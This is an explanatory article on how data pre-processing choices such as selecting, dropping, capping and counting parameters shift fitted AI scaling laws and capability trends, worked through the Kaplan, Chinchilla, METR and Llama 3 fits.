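# How preparing the data changes fitted AI scaling laws and capability trends

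## What is done to the data before a trend is fitted

A scaling law is a formula that predicts an AI model's error or score from its size, its training data or the amount of computation used to train it. A capability trend is a curve that relates a measure of what AI systems can do to their release dates. To fit either one, researchers collect results from many models, choose a formula with a few unknown numbers, and search for the values that bring it closest to those results. Companies use scaling laws to decide how large a model to train on a given budget, and forecasters extend capability trends into future years.

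Pre-processing is anything the analyst does to the observations between collecting them and fitting a trend, such as leaving some out or putting them on another scale. Researchers often treat it as routine and say little about it. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws. Only 29 describe how the researchers evaluated their models, and only 19 come with analysis code. When Li and colleagues varied the choices one at a time in their own tests, every choice they tried had some effect on the fitted law.

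### The loss surface

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Its loss is a number for how badly it predicts, so lower is better. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and described their final loss with this formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), and D is the number of tokens it is trained on. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data. It should correspond to the entropy of natural text, the part of language nobody could predict. A/N^α is the loss added because the model is finite, and B/D^β is the loss added because the model is trained for a finite time on a finite sample of text. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β determine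 how fast they shrink as N and D grow. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) lists two published estimates of α, 0.339 and 0.348. With either estimate, doubling the number of parameters reduces A/N^α by about a fifth but doesn't change E, so the curve flattens as the loss approaches E.

The exponents matter because they determine how to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training data. Training takes roughly C = 6ND arithmetic operations (FLOP), and the model size with the lowest loss for a given C grows as C^a, where a = β/(α + β). Hoffmann and colleagues got a = 0.46 from this formula, and 0.50 and 0.49 from two other analyses of the same runs. If compute increases a hundredfold, the best model becomes 8.3 times larger with an exponent of 0.46 and 10 times larger with 0.50. Hoffmann and colleagues then tested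 their predictions from the 400 runs by training a much larger model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters.

Most researchers find the five unknown numbers using a procedure that Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) describe in detail in *Ambiguous Fits*. It compares the logarithms of predicted and observed losses, penalises large errors less than squaring would, starts the search from a grid of initial guesses and keeps the best result. According to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), the formula is easy to interpret, but it often fits significantly worse than the alternatives and lacks theoretical support.

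### Capability against release date

The simplest capability trend is a straight line, y = a + bt, where y is the capability measure, t the release date and b the growth per year. If y grows exponentially, the analyst fits the line to its logarithm instead. With base-2 logarithms, the doubling time is 1/b years.

The research organisation METR measures an AI model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model has a 50% chance of completing. Task length is the time a skilled human would need. In METR's first data set, which *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) revised, the time horizon of the leading models doubled about every 196 days between 2019 and 2025.

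A straight line fitted to benchmark scores can predict a score above 100%, which is impossible. If the best score goes from 60% to 75% to 90% in successive years, the line predicts 105% for the next. The usual remedy is to apply the logit transform, logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. It turns 50% into 0, 90% into 2.2 and 99% into 4.6, and it has no upper limit. The step from 90% to 99% therefore counts for slightly more than the step from 50% to 90%. The reverse transform, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), is S-shaped, so a straight line fitted to the logits becomes an S-curve when converted back to scores.

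In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) use an S-curve because they assume that a score rises roughly in line with capability while the benchmark is of suitable difficulty, and flattens where the questions are too hard or too easy for the model. They write score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)), where σ is the S-shaped function, and estimate all three quantities jointly from many benchmarks. The research organisation Epoch AI uses the same method, on a different scale, to produce its Epoch Capabilities Index. METR also fits an S-curve, with the logarithm of task length on the horizontal axis, and takes the time horizon to be the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

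Both groups fit the curve to the raw results. If an analyst instead converts each score to a logit and then fits a line, scores of 0% and 100% need pre-processing because their logits are infinite. The analyst has to either drop those scores or move them slightly toward 50%.

### From raw results to a fitted line

Mlodozeniec and Frei divide scaling-law work into designing the runs, training the models, evaluating them and fitting the law. Pre-processing comes between evaluation and fitting. Most of it consists of selecting, dropping, capping, rescaling, smoothing, splicing and detrending the data.

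Selecting means keeping only the observations that meet a rule. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) trained models with many different settings at each combination of model size and data, then fitted the loss surface to only the lowest-loss run from each combination. In capability trends, the common form of selection is the best-so-far series, which keeps only models that beat all earlier ones.

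Researchers also drop observations that look unreliable or unhelpful. Li and colleagues describe one team that left out its smallest models, two that excluded measurements from early in training, and another that removed runs that had done badly because they had too many parameters or had repeated their data too often. Ho and colleagues dropped every AI model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models do little to link the benchmarks to one another. That left 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores. They also tried other cut-offs and got very similar results, a check that more studies could make.

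Capping a variable means lowering every value above a limit to that limit. Only 5 of METR's 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times, and the rest relied on estimates. In noisy data the most extreme values tend to be exaggerated, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than their labels. As a test, METR (2026) capped task lengths at eight hours in a March note on modelling assumptions, and the 50% horizons of recent models fell by 10–15%. This fall alone does not show that the labels were too long, because the cap would lower the horizons even if the labels were accurate.

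Some ways of rescaling data are harmless, while others change the fitted trend. The scale used by Ho and colleagues has no natural zero or unit, so they set both using one benchmark, WinoGrande. On that scale, the leading models gained 0.55 units a year. A different reference benchmark would change that number but not the ratio between growth in two periods. Taking logarithms, however, changes which curves look straight and how much weight each error gets. Li and colleagues advise against the common practice of taking logs to turn a power law into a straight line and then running a linear regression, because the transform exaggerates errors at small values.

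Smoothing reduces the short-term fluctuations in a series. In one of their three approaches, Hoffmann and colleagues smoothed the loss curve of each training run, interpolated between its points and then found the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. They fitted the power law to the resulting 1,500 points. Because these points came from far fewer runs, neighbouring points share random errors, and together they carry less information than 1,500 independent points would.

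When a test changes, analysts often splice the old results to the new ones. METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026 and re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. It did not rerun OpenAI's early models GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so it joined their old values to the new series. The spliced trend has the same doubling time as the old one, 196 days, partly because both include the same three early values.

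Detrending subtracts a fitted time trend and keeps the remainder. Suppose a yearly index reads 10, 13, 14, 17. The best-fitting line rises by 2.2 a year, and the detrended series is −0.2, +0.6, −0.6, +0.2. This series may show which years were above the trend, but it no longer shows the growth, and economists have found that the choice of trend can affect what remains.

### Bias and a changed estimand

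Any of these operations can change the fitted number, either by biasing the estimate or by changing the estimand, which is the quantity the analysis sets out to estimate. An operation biases the estimate if the estimand stays the same but the result is wrong on average, however many observations there are. It changes the estimand if the result is a sound estimate of a different quantity.

METR's new task suite mainly changed what its trend measures. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the old tasks and 131 days on the new ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and it accepts a "slight change in the quantity being estimated" in exchange for a better suite. Both figures may be correct because they describe progress on different pools of tasks, so it would be a mistake to read the drop as an acceleration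 of AI progress.

The same step can be appropriate for one claim and misleading for another. Keeping only the best run for each model size and data size shows what a well-tuned run achieves, rather than a typical one. Even for well-tuned runs, it makes the loss look somewhat too low, because the lowest of several noisy losses is partly luck, and this bias grows with the number of settings the researchers tried. It helps to write down what the processed data measure. A frontier-only series measures growth in the best available capability. A series limited to models that scored above 60% measures growth only among those models, which is rarely the quantity of interest.

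### Selection on the outcome

That last filter is an example of selection on the outcome, which means keeping or dropping observations based on the value the analysis is meant to explain. For example, suppose the true relationship is y = x, and noise adds or subtracts 1 equally often at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3. Suppose also that the filter keeps only the points where y is at least 1.

| x | All values of y | Values kept (y ≥ 1) | Average noise in the kept values |
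|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1, 1 | 1 | +1 |
| 1 | 0, 2 | 2 | +1 |
| 2 | 1, 3 | 1, 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 2, 4 | 2, 4 | 0 |

All eight points give a least-squares slope of exactly 1. The six that remain are (0,1), (1,2), (2,1), (2,3), (3,2) and (3,4). Their mean is 11/6 in x and 13/6 in y. The products of the x and y deviations sum to 25/6 and the squared x deviations sum to 41/6, so the slope is 25/41, or 0.61. At x = 6 the fitted line predicts 4.7, but the true value is 6, and repeating every point a thousand times would give the same line.

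The last column of the table shows why. Points at low x pass the threshold only if their noise is positive enough, while points at high x pass without that help. Among the points that remain, the noise therefore depends on x, and least squares cannot separate that dependence from the effect of x itself. Removing the high values instead, by keeping only points with y of at most 2, also gives 0.61.

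If we keep only the points where x is at least 1, both the lucky and the unlucky value remain at x = 1, 2 and 3. The noise still averages zero at each x, so the slope stays at 1. *Coping with Selection Effects* (Mantz, 2019), a primer for astronomers, gives the general reason, which is that the data are complete at every x that remains.

Mantz ran a larger version of this experiment on 10,000 simulated galaxy clusters with a true slope of 1. He kept the 658 whose measured brightness passed a threshold, and a fit that ignored this selection tended towards shallower slopes. Economists know the problem from James Heckman's 1970s work on women's wages, recounted in *Sample selection models for discrete and other non-Gaussian response variables* (2016). Wages are observed only for women who work, and the missing wages are probably towards the low end. Leaving them out biases the estimated effects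 of age and education.

Selecting the data can also make the slope too high. In a simulation in *Semiparametric correction for endogenous truncation bias with Vox Populi based participation decision* (2019), a coefficient averages 2.00 in the full sample and 2.59 in the selected sample, and the upward bias persists as the sample grows.

Selecting on the predictor is safe only under certain conditions, one of which is that the predictor has no measurement error. When Mantz selected on a noisy measurement of mass instead of on brightness, the bias was smaller but still clear, unless the analysis also modelled the selection. Release dates are known almost exactly, but human task times and the training compute of undisclosed models are not. Mantz also warns about selecting on a second outcome that is correlated with the first. By the same logic, keeping only the leaders on one benchmark and fitting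 their scores on another does not avoid the bias.

Filtering the data can also change the fit if the formula has the wrong shape, even when runs are not selected by their loss. If the true relationship were y = x², the best straight line would have a slope of 3 over x = 0 to 3 and a slope of 4 over x = 1 to 3. Something similar may have happened when Li and colleagues filtered runs by training tokens per parameter, without regard to loss. They fitted the loss surface first only to runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, and then only to runs with at least 22. Above 10^22 FLOP, the first fit gave an optimum below 18 tokens per parameter and the second gave one above 22.

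Different scaling laws can often fit the same loss data about equally well, which makes the fitted law more sensitive to how the data are prepared. Mlodozeniec and Frei took four published sets of training runs and searched for laws that fit each set at least as well as the law found by the standard procedure. When these laws were extrapolated to 300 times the largest training compute in the data, their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. When such different laws fit the data similarly well, removing a handful of runs could be enough to change which one the fitting procedure selects.

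## Parameter counts and small models in the Kaplan and Chinchilla scaling laws

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the number of training tokens as C^0.27, where C is training compute. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) estimated exponents of about 0.50 for both, a result most researchers now call the Chinchilla law. With a hundred times more compute, the best model becomes 29 times larger and its training data 3.5 times larger under the Kaplan law, while both become 10 times larger under the Chinchilla law.

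The Kaplan and Chinchilla laws roughly agree for small compute budgets. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) restates the Kaplan law as N = 3.6 × 10^−6 · C^0.73, where N is the number of parameters and C is training compute in FLOP. At 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, the Kaplan law gives 1.6 billion parameters and 12 billion tokens, while the Chinchilla law gives 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens. At a hundred times that budget, the Kaplan law gives 47 billion parameters and 42 billion tokens, while the Chinchilla law gives 10 billion parameters and 205 billion tokens.

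Developers followed the Kaplan law for about two years. DeepMind trained Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, on only 300 billion tokens. It then used the same compute to train Chinchilla, which had a quarter as many parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every task. That result favours the Chinchilla law for large models, but it doesn't explain why the Kaplan exponent was so high.

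Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that their results differed from Kaplan's because of the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually raise it briefly at the start of training and then gradually lower it. The Kaplan runs all used the same long schedule, so the loss measured partway through a run was higher than a run with a shorter schedule would have reached. Hoffmann and colleagues also pointed out that many of the Kaplan models had fewer than 100 million parameters, and that the relationship between compute and loss curves slightly at larger scales.

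### Leaving out the embeddings

A language model stores a vector of d numbers, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. With the Kaplan vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the embeddings take 50,257·d parameters. The model's l layers hold about 12·l·d² more. Kaplan and colleagues counted only the parameters in the layers and calculated compute from that smaller number. They did this because models of different depths fell on a single loss curve when they left the embeddings out, but not when they included them. Their models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion non-embedding parameters.

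Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, worked out what exponent the Chinchilla loss surface would produce if someone measured it in the Kaplan way. They began with the relation between the two parameter counts. If a model's depth grows in proportion to its width, the layers grow as d³ but the embeddings only as d, so the embeddings grow as the cube root of the layers. Fitted to the Chinchilla model sizes, this gives

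N_total = N + ωN^(1/3), with ω = 47,491,

where N is now the non-embedding count. They put N_total into the size term of the loss surface and replaced D with C/(6N), where C leaves out the embedding compute. Minimising the loss at each C then gives the best N. The result is a curve on logarithmic axes, not a straight line, and its local slope g satisfies

1/g = 1 − (1/β)·(N^(2/3) + ω/9)/(N^(2/3) + ω/3) + ((α + 1)/β)·(N^(2/3) + ω/3)/(N^(2/3) + ω).

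The table shows the results of both formulas at five model sizes, with α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. These values come from *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication of the Chinchilla fit.

| Non-embedding parameters | Embedding parameters | Embedding share of total | Local exponent g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4.7 million | 83% | 0.96 |
| 10 million | 10 million | 51% | 0.85 |
| 100 million | 22 million | 18% | 0.61 |
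| 1 billion | 47 million | 5% | 0.54 |
| 10 billion | 102 million | 1% | 0.52 |

The steeper slope at small sizes has two causes. First, the Kaplan count leaves out embedding parameters, which makes the same growth look larger. When the layers grow from 1 million to 10 million parameters, the non-embedding count rises tenfold, but the total rises only 3.5 times, from 5.7 million to 20.2 million. Second, leaving out the embeddings also leaves out their compute, which understates how much compute small models use. At low compute budgets, the apparent best model is therefore too small and trained on too many tokens. This error shrinks as budgets grow, so the apparent best size rises faster than the true one.

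To get a single exponent, Pearce and Song simulated training curves for 20 models, ranging from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, excluding embeddings, and fitted a power law to the lowest losses. They got 0.78 with the replication's constants and 0.74 with the original Chinchilla constants. They also trained five real models, all with fewer than 5 million parameters, and got 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

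The match with 0.73 is good, but it depends partly on how Pearce and Song spaced their model sizes. Kaplan and colleagues didn't list theirs, so Pearce and Song assumed even spacing on a logarithmic scale. The local exponent varies so much with size that a different spacing could have given a noticeably different result. The models that Pearce and Song actually trained were also tiny and read only 16 tokens of context.

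The same choices affect how fast the loss seems to fall. The Kaplan fit was L ∝ C^−0.057, with no constant E for irreducible loss, while the Chinchilla surface implies that L − E falls as C^−0.178. When Pearce and Song fitted the Kaplan form to their simulated small models, they got exponents of −0.069 and −0.066, not far from the published value. Suppose the loss starts at 3.0 and E is 1.82. After a hundredfold increase in compute, the Kaplan formula gives a loss of 2.31 and the Chinchilla formula gives 2.34. After another hundredfold increase, they give 1.77 and 2.05, and the Kaplan value is below the irreducible loss. Two formulas can therefore give similar results over a narrow range of compute but disagree badly outside it.

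### Rerunning the experiments

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, instead trained new models in 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters. They used two collections of web text and did over 900 training runs. They started with a close copy of the Kaplan setup, then corrected it in stages.

| Setup | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Exponent on RefinedWeb |
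|---|---|---|
| Copy of the Kaplan setup | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Last layer's compute counted | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Warmup also shortened | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Learning-rate decay also matched to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Optimizer tuned for each model size, constant learning rate after warmup | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The last layer turns the model's final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. It has as many parameters as the embedding table but takes far more computation to use, since looking up an embedding takes almost none. Kaplan and colleagues counted neither the last layer nor the embedding table. Without the last layer, the smallest model in the rerun shrinks from 5.17 million parameters to 0.33 million, while the largest loses only 8%. Counting this layer lowered the exponent by 0.17 on one dataset and 0.13 on the other.

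The Kaplan warmup lasted 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens. For small models, that was at least as long as the optimal training run, so they needed extra tokens to get past the warmup. Once budgets were large enough that this was no longer necessary, the optimal number of tokens grew slowly and most of the extra compute went into model size. Porian and colleagues set the number of warmup tokens equal to the number of parameters, which lowered the exponent by another 0.10.

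Matching the learning-rate decay to each run, the remedy Hoffmann and colleagues had in mind, lowered the exponent by only 0.03. Tuning the optimizer lowered it more. With the large Kaplan batches, the best small models trained for only a few hundred steps, which was probably too few. For each model size, Porian and colleagues separately tuned the batch size, the learning rate and β2, which controls how the optimizer averages past gradients. That lowered the exponent from 0.60 to about 0.50 without any decay.

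These reductions depend somewhat on the order of the corrections. On RefinedWeb, tuning the optimizer lowered the exponent by 0.105 after the other two main corrections and by 0.118 without them. Porian and colleagues also assumed 20 tokens per parameter, the Chinchilla ratio, when tuning, which could have biased the result towards the Chinchilla law. They examined this bias and concluded that it was probably small.

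Kaplan and colleagues had noticed the batch-size problem themselves. They corrected for it after training, by replacing the compute of each run with an estimate of what a run with small batches would have needed:

C_min = C/(1 + B/B_crit)

B is the batch size, and B_crit is the size above which larger batches start to waste compute. B_crit is smaller when the loss is high, so the formula reduces the compute of small runs the most. That stretches the compute axis and lowers the exponent from 0.88 to the published 0.73. When Porian and colleagues tuned the optimizer but left the other two problems in place, they got 0.717. This pre-processing therefore seems to have improved the estimate.

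### How far the two explanations agree

Both teams found that how parameters or compute were counted was the largest single cause of the gap between the Kaplan and Chinchilla exponents, and both got an exponent near 0.5 without learning-rate decay. Pearce and Song describe the embeddings as missing parameters, and Porian and colleagues describe the last layer as missing compute, but both add back the same number, vocabulary size times width.

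The two papers differ on how much this explains. In Pearce and Song's calculation, the count and the small models account for the entire gap between 0.50 and 0.73, leaving no effect for the warmup. In the rerun by Porian and colleagues, the count accounts for between two fifths and a half of the total change, and the warmup has a clear effect of its own. Porian and colleagues changed the training setup directly and used about a thousand times more compute than Pearce and Song used for their own runs, so their estimates of the separate effects are probably more reliable. Pearce and Song explain more clearly why the curve bends, using almost entirely published numbers.

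Counting parameters, counting compute and adjusting for batch size are all data preparation, and anyone with the original training logs could redo them. Correcting the warmup and optimizer settings requires new training runs, because those settings changed the losses.

The range of model sizes is a choice about which data to collect, and using small models biased the Kaplan exponent because it was combined with leaving out embedding parameters. Small models alone needn't bias the exponent, since Pearce and Song got 0.49 from models with fewer than 5 million parameters when they counted all parameters. Leaving out the embeddings would have had little effect if all the models had been large. The steep exponent may describe small models reasonably well in terms of non-embedding parameters, but it became a serious error when developers used it to choose the size of GPT-3, which had over a hundred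 times more parameters than the largest Kaplan model.

### Work since 2025

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, tested how errors in parameter counts affect the fitted law. The published Chinchilla counts differ from those of a standard formula by up to 15.2%, but the fitted law is almost the same with either set. Multiplying every count by a constant also barely changes the exponents, because the coefficient A absorbs it. Adding a constant has a larger effect because it changes the counts of small models by a larger percentage than those of large ones. The fitted α was 0.199 when they subtracted about 40 million parameters from every model and 0.481 when they added 40 million. If β stays near 0.37, this increase in α lowers the exponent relating compute-optimal model size to compute from 0.65 to 0.43. Leaving out embeddings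 is close to subtracting a constant, so the result supports Pearce and Song's explanation.

Attention compute, which the 6ND rule ignores, fits the same pattern. In the rerun by Porian and colleagues, including it raised effective model sizes fairly evenly, by 10–21%, and the exponents hardly changed. Dropping a small model can also have little effect on the exponent. For image-generating models, *Abra* (2026) gives an exponent of 0.467 with its smallest model, which has 60 million parameters, and 0.470 without it.

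Recent papers still disagree about why the Kaplan and Chinchilla scaling laws differ. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) adopts the explanation by Porian and colleagues. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) instead attributes the difference to the use of early losses from runs that hadn't converged. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the rerun, which recovered an exponent of 0.50 from runs that also stopped well before convergence.

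The exponent for model size isn't always 0.50 either. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, refitted the runs behind Meta's Llama 3 and got a data exponent of 0.537, which implies 0.463 for model size. They also list studies in which one of α and β is two to three times the other. If β is twice α, the exponent for model size is 0.67, not far below the Kaplan value.

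Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, question the formula itself. The Chinchilla surface adds separate terms for model size and data, so the benefit of more data is the same for a small model as for a large one. The Kaplan formula let the two interact. Videau and colleagues restore this with one extra exponent, k:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

On their own 134 runs, the average error for models well beyond the fitted range fell from 5.2% to 0.7%. On a larger public set it fell only from 2.5% to 2.3%, so the gain at the largest scales is less certain. The choice of formula still matters for planning, because at the compute of today's largest training runs, the two formulas' optimal ratios of tokens to parameters differ by a factor of 100. For the same compute budget, their optimal model sizes therefore differ by a factor of 10.

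## Outliers and discarded training runs in Chinchilla-type fits

Hoffmann and colleagues got a lower exponent for model size from fitting the loss surface than from their other two analyses. Tamay Besiroglu and three colleagues at Epoch AI repeated that fit in *Chinchilla Scaling*, using data they recovered from a published figure.

### Reconstructing the Chinchilla runs

The figure is a scatter plot in which each point's position gives a model's size and training compute, and its colour gives the final loss. Besiroglu and colleagues saved the figure in a vector format, which stores each point's coordinates and colour as text, and converted these to numbers using the axis labels and colour scale. They recovered 245 of the more than 400 runs. The scale has only 256 colours for losses between 2 and 5, so the recovered losses are accurate to about 0.01.

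Five of the 245 runs were outliers, with losses up to 70% higher than those of other runs with similar compute. They were large models trained with about 10^19 FLOP on fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. Besiroglu and colleagues couldn't explain the high losses. They left the five runs out of their main fit and repeated the fit with all 245 as a check.

| Fit | α | β | a = β/(α + β) | Best tokens per parameter at 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP |
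|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.452 | 93 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 0.339 | 0.285 | 0.456 | 59 |
| Refit to 240 runs, without the outliers | 0.348 | 0.366 | 0.513 | 18 |
| Refit to 245 runs, with the outliers | 0.345 | 0.452 | 0.567 | 6 |

The last column uses Chinchilla's own compute budget and follows from the fitted constants, including A and B.

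Rounding explains the difference between the first two rows. Hoffmann and colleagues printed β as 0.28, but comments in the source file of their paper give 0.2849. This small change matters because D is so large. At 10^11 tokens, rounding raises B/D^β by 13%, which adds about 0.04 to the predicted loss. Rounding causes most of the poor fit to the reconstructed data. Besiroglu and colleagues measured the fit by its log-likelihood, where higher is better, and got 562 with the printed constants, 838 with the unrounded ones and 880 with their own.

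The optimizer had a larger effect on the exponent a. Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the fitting error over the runs instead of summing it, which made the error so small that the optimizer stopped before it reached the minimum. One of the lead authors later confirmed this. The optimizer also stopped early each time they resampled the data to estimate their uncertainty, so they reported an implausibly narrow interval for a, from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval this narrow would require about 600,000 training runs. When they let the optimizer finish, a rose to 0.513, which is consistent with the other two Chinchilla analyses.

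Neither error involved the data. The reconstruction covers only part of the original runs, but a statistical test showed that the constants differ by far more than they would if the missing runs were a random sample. By then, other researchers had already relied on the original constants. The web version of *Chinchilla Scaling* lists as examples some of Epoch's own work and TeenyTinyLlama, a small language model whose developers used the constants to choose its size.

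Besiroglu and colleagues say that keeping the five outliers would not change their main conclusions. This holds for their criticism of the original fit, which is worse than theirs by about the same amount with or without the outliers, but the fitted law changes a good deal. Adding the five runs to the other 240 raises β from 0.366 to 0.452 and more than doubles its standard error. Their table still gives a as 0.512 for this fit, and they put the optimum at 25.6 tokens per parameter. However, the α and β in the same table imply that a is 0.567, and the fitted constants imply an optimum of about 6 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's budget.

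There is a good case for leaving out the five runs. Their high losses drew attention to them, but they also have the lowest ratios of tokens to parameters in the data. A rule that excludes runs below 0.4 tokens per parameter selects on a predictor, so it wouldn't by itself bias the fit. It would only restrict the law to models trained above that ratio, which is reasonable if the aim is to plan a model trained on around 20 tokens per parameter. The argument would be stronger if the rule had been chosen before the losses were examined.

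*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) uses a riskier filter because it selects runs by their outcome. It drops the 80 runs with the highest losses, limits the range of compute and estimates the best model sizes from the remaining 323 runs. Low-compute runs have higher losses, so the filter mostly removes those, and at any one budget it first removes the models furthest from the best size. The resulting exponents, 0.52 for model size and 0.48 for data, are close to the 0.5 that the paper's theory predicts, but filtering by loss makes this agreement weaker evidence for the theory.

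### Fitting a parabola at each compute budget

One of the other two Chinchilla analyses, now known as Approach 2, uses IsoFLOP curves instead of fitting the whole loss surface. Each curve shows the losses of models of different sizes trained with the same compute. Within that budget, a small model can be trained on many tokens and a large one on only a few. Loss is high at both extremes, so the curve is U-shaped.

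Approach 2 has three steps:

1. Train models of several sizes at each of several compute budgets.
2. For each budget, fit a parabola to the loss as a function of log N, and take its lowest point as the best model size.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the best size against the logarithm of compute. Its slope is the exponent a.

The method is popular because each step after training needs only a simple regression. Czech and colleagues list Meta, DeepSeek, Microsoft and Amazon among its users. Some researchers apply it to very few runs. *Scaling Collider Event Generation with Residual-Quantized Tokens* (2026), a study of models that generate simulated particle collisions, accepts any budget with at least four points. Three points determine a parabola exactly, so with four there is almost no way to tell whether a parabola is the right shape.

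An IsoFLOP curve is not really a parabola. Let N* be the true best size for a given budget and w = ln(N/N*). If the Chinchilla formula holds, the loss along the curve is

L = E + P·e^(−αw) + Q·e^(βw),

where P and Q are the values of the size term and the data term at N*. The slope is zero there, so αP = βQ. Expanding around that point gives

L ≈ L* + (K/2)·(w² + ((β − α)/3)·w³), with K = αP(α + β).

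L* is the lowest loss and K is the curvature. The cubic term disappears only if α and β are equal. If α is larger, the loss rises faster for models that are too small than for models that are too large. A parabola has to be symmetric, so the best-fitting one moves its lowest point towards larger models. With 15 model sizes spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from N*/k to kN*, least squares moves it by about

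shift in ln N ≈ 0.114·(α − β)·(ln k)².

With the printed Chinchilla exponents, 0.34 and 0.28, the shift is 0.3% for k = 2 and about 5% for k = 16. Noise does not cause this shift, and training more models over the same range would barely reduce it.

Czech and colleagues found the same bias in simulated runs without noise. They report that the intercept of the final line is off by 0.3% when the runs range from half to twice the best size (±2x), and by 4.1% when they range from a sixteenth to sixteen times the best size (±16x). These are percentages of an intercept on a logarithmic scale, and they correspond to underestimating training tokens by 0.3% and 5.1%. The slope is still correct because the shift is the same at every budget. The bias is larger for less symmetric surfaces. With α = 0.465 and β = 0.155, the ±16x range gives 23% too few tokens.

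In a real study nobody knows the best model size in advance, so the range of sizes tested may also be misplaced. In an earlier web version, Czech and colleagues calculated the combined effect for the Chinchilla surface by fitting Approach 2 to budgets from 10^17 to 10^21 FLOP and predicting the best number of tokens at 10^24 FLOP.

| Range of models | Centred on the true optimum | Centred on three times the optimal tokens | Centre drifts from the optimum to three times the optimal tokens |
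|---|---|---|---|
| ±2x | −0.3% | +7.1% | +11.6% |
| ±4x | −1.3% | +5.7% | +9.8% |
| ±8x | −2.9% | +3.4% | +6.9% |
| ±16x | −5.1% | +0.2% | +3.1% |

A narrow range reduces the error from asymmetry but increases the error from a misplaced centre. The 0.2% result is near-perfect only because these two errors happen to cancel. Drift is the most serious problem because it changes the slope, so the error grows as the line is extended.

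For the Chinchilla surface, these errors are all smaller than the statistical uncertainty. Besiroglu and colleagues put the standard error of the exponent a at about 0.018, which gives an 18% error in model size when compute increases ten-thousandfold. The bias matters more for models of images or audio, where α and β often differ more.

### Filtering the Llama 3 and Chinchilla runs

To estimate the cost in practice, Czech and colleagues recovered the IsoFLOP runs behind Meta's Llama 3 from a published figure. They extrapolated two fits to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the training compute of the largest Llama 3 model. Approach 2 gave about 60% more tokens than a direct fit of the loss surface (Approach 3), and therefore a smaller model. They calculated that the best split between parameters and tokens would reach the same loss with 6.5% less compute, saving $1.4 million at their assumed prices (90%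 interval: $412,000 to $2.9 million). A 60% error in tokens wastes so little compute because the loss changes slowly near the optimum.

The shape of the parabola probably explains only a small part of this 6.5% waste. When Czech and colleagues simulated runs from a fitted Llama 3 surface, with a narrow range and a drifting centre, the waste was only 0.2%, or $39,000. The Llama 3 values of α and β are nearly equal, so asymmetry causes little bias. Most of the waste must come from other features of the real runs, such as ranges that are further off centre than in the simulation, or unusual losses in a few runs.

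Czech and colleagues then tried removing the runs that caused trouble, in four stages:

1. They removed models of almost the same size at the same budget, then dropped any budget with fewer than six runs left.
2. They removed runs far out on the longer arm of a curve. The limit was 2.5 times the distance from the parabola's lowest point to the nearer end of the curve. They also fitted a flexible curve through the other runs at each budget and removed any run whose loss was far from it.
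3. They dropped a whole budget if its parabola opened downwards, or if its curvature could have been zero given the noise.
4. They again dropped any budget with fewer than six runs.

The waste on the Llama 3 data fell to almost nothing, and nearly all of the improvement came from stages 2 and 3. On the Chinchilla data, the same two stages reduced the waste from 37.9% to 12.5% when extrapolating to Chinchilla's own budget. The flexible curve flagged 28 runs across six sets, each at one end of its IsoFLOP curve.

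Discarding sound runs can reduce the error in a fit. A run far from the best model size contains useful information about the loss surface, but a parabola has the wrong shape to capture it. Removing the run keeps the fit within the range where a parabola is a good approximation. Filtering runs by their loss also doesn't automatically bias the result, because the fit is used to estimate the model size at which loss is lowest, not the loss itself.

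Stage 3 may still affect the largest budgets most. On the Chinchilla surface, the curvature K shrinks in proportion to L − E, so a hundredfold increase in compute makes an IsoFLOP curve about 2.3 times shallower. If the noise is the same at every budget, the largest budgets are the most likely to fail the curvature test, and they are also the closest to the budget the researchers want to predict.

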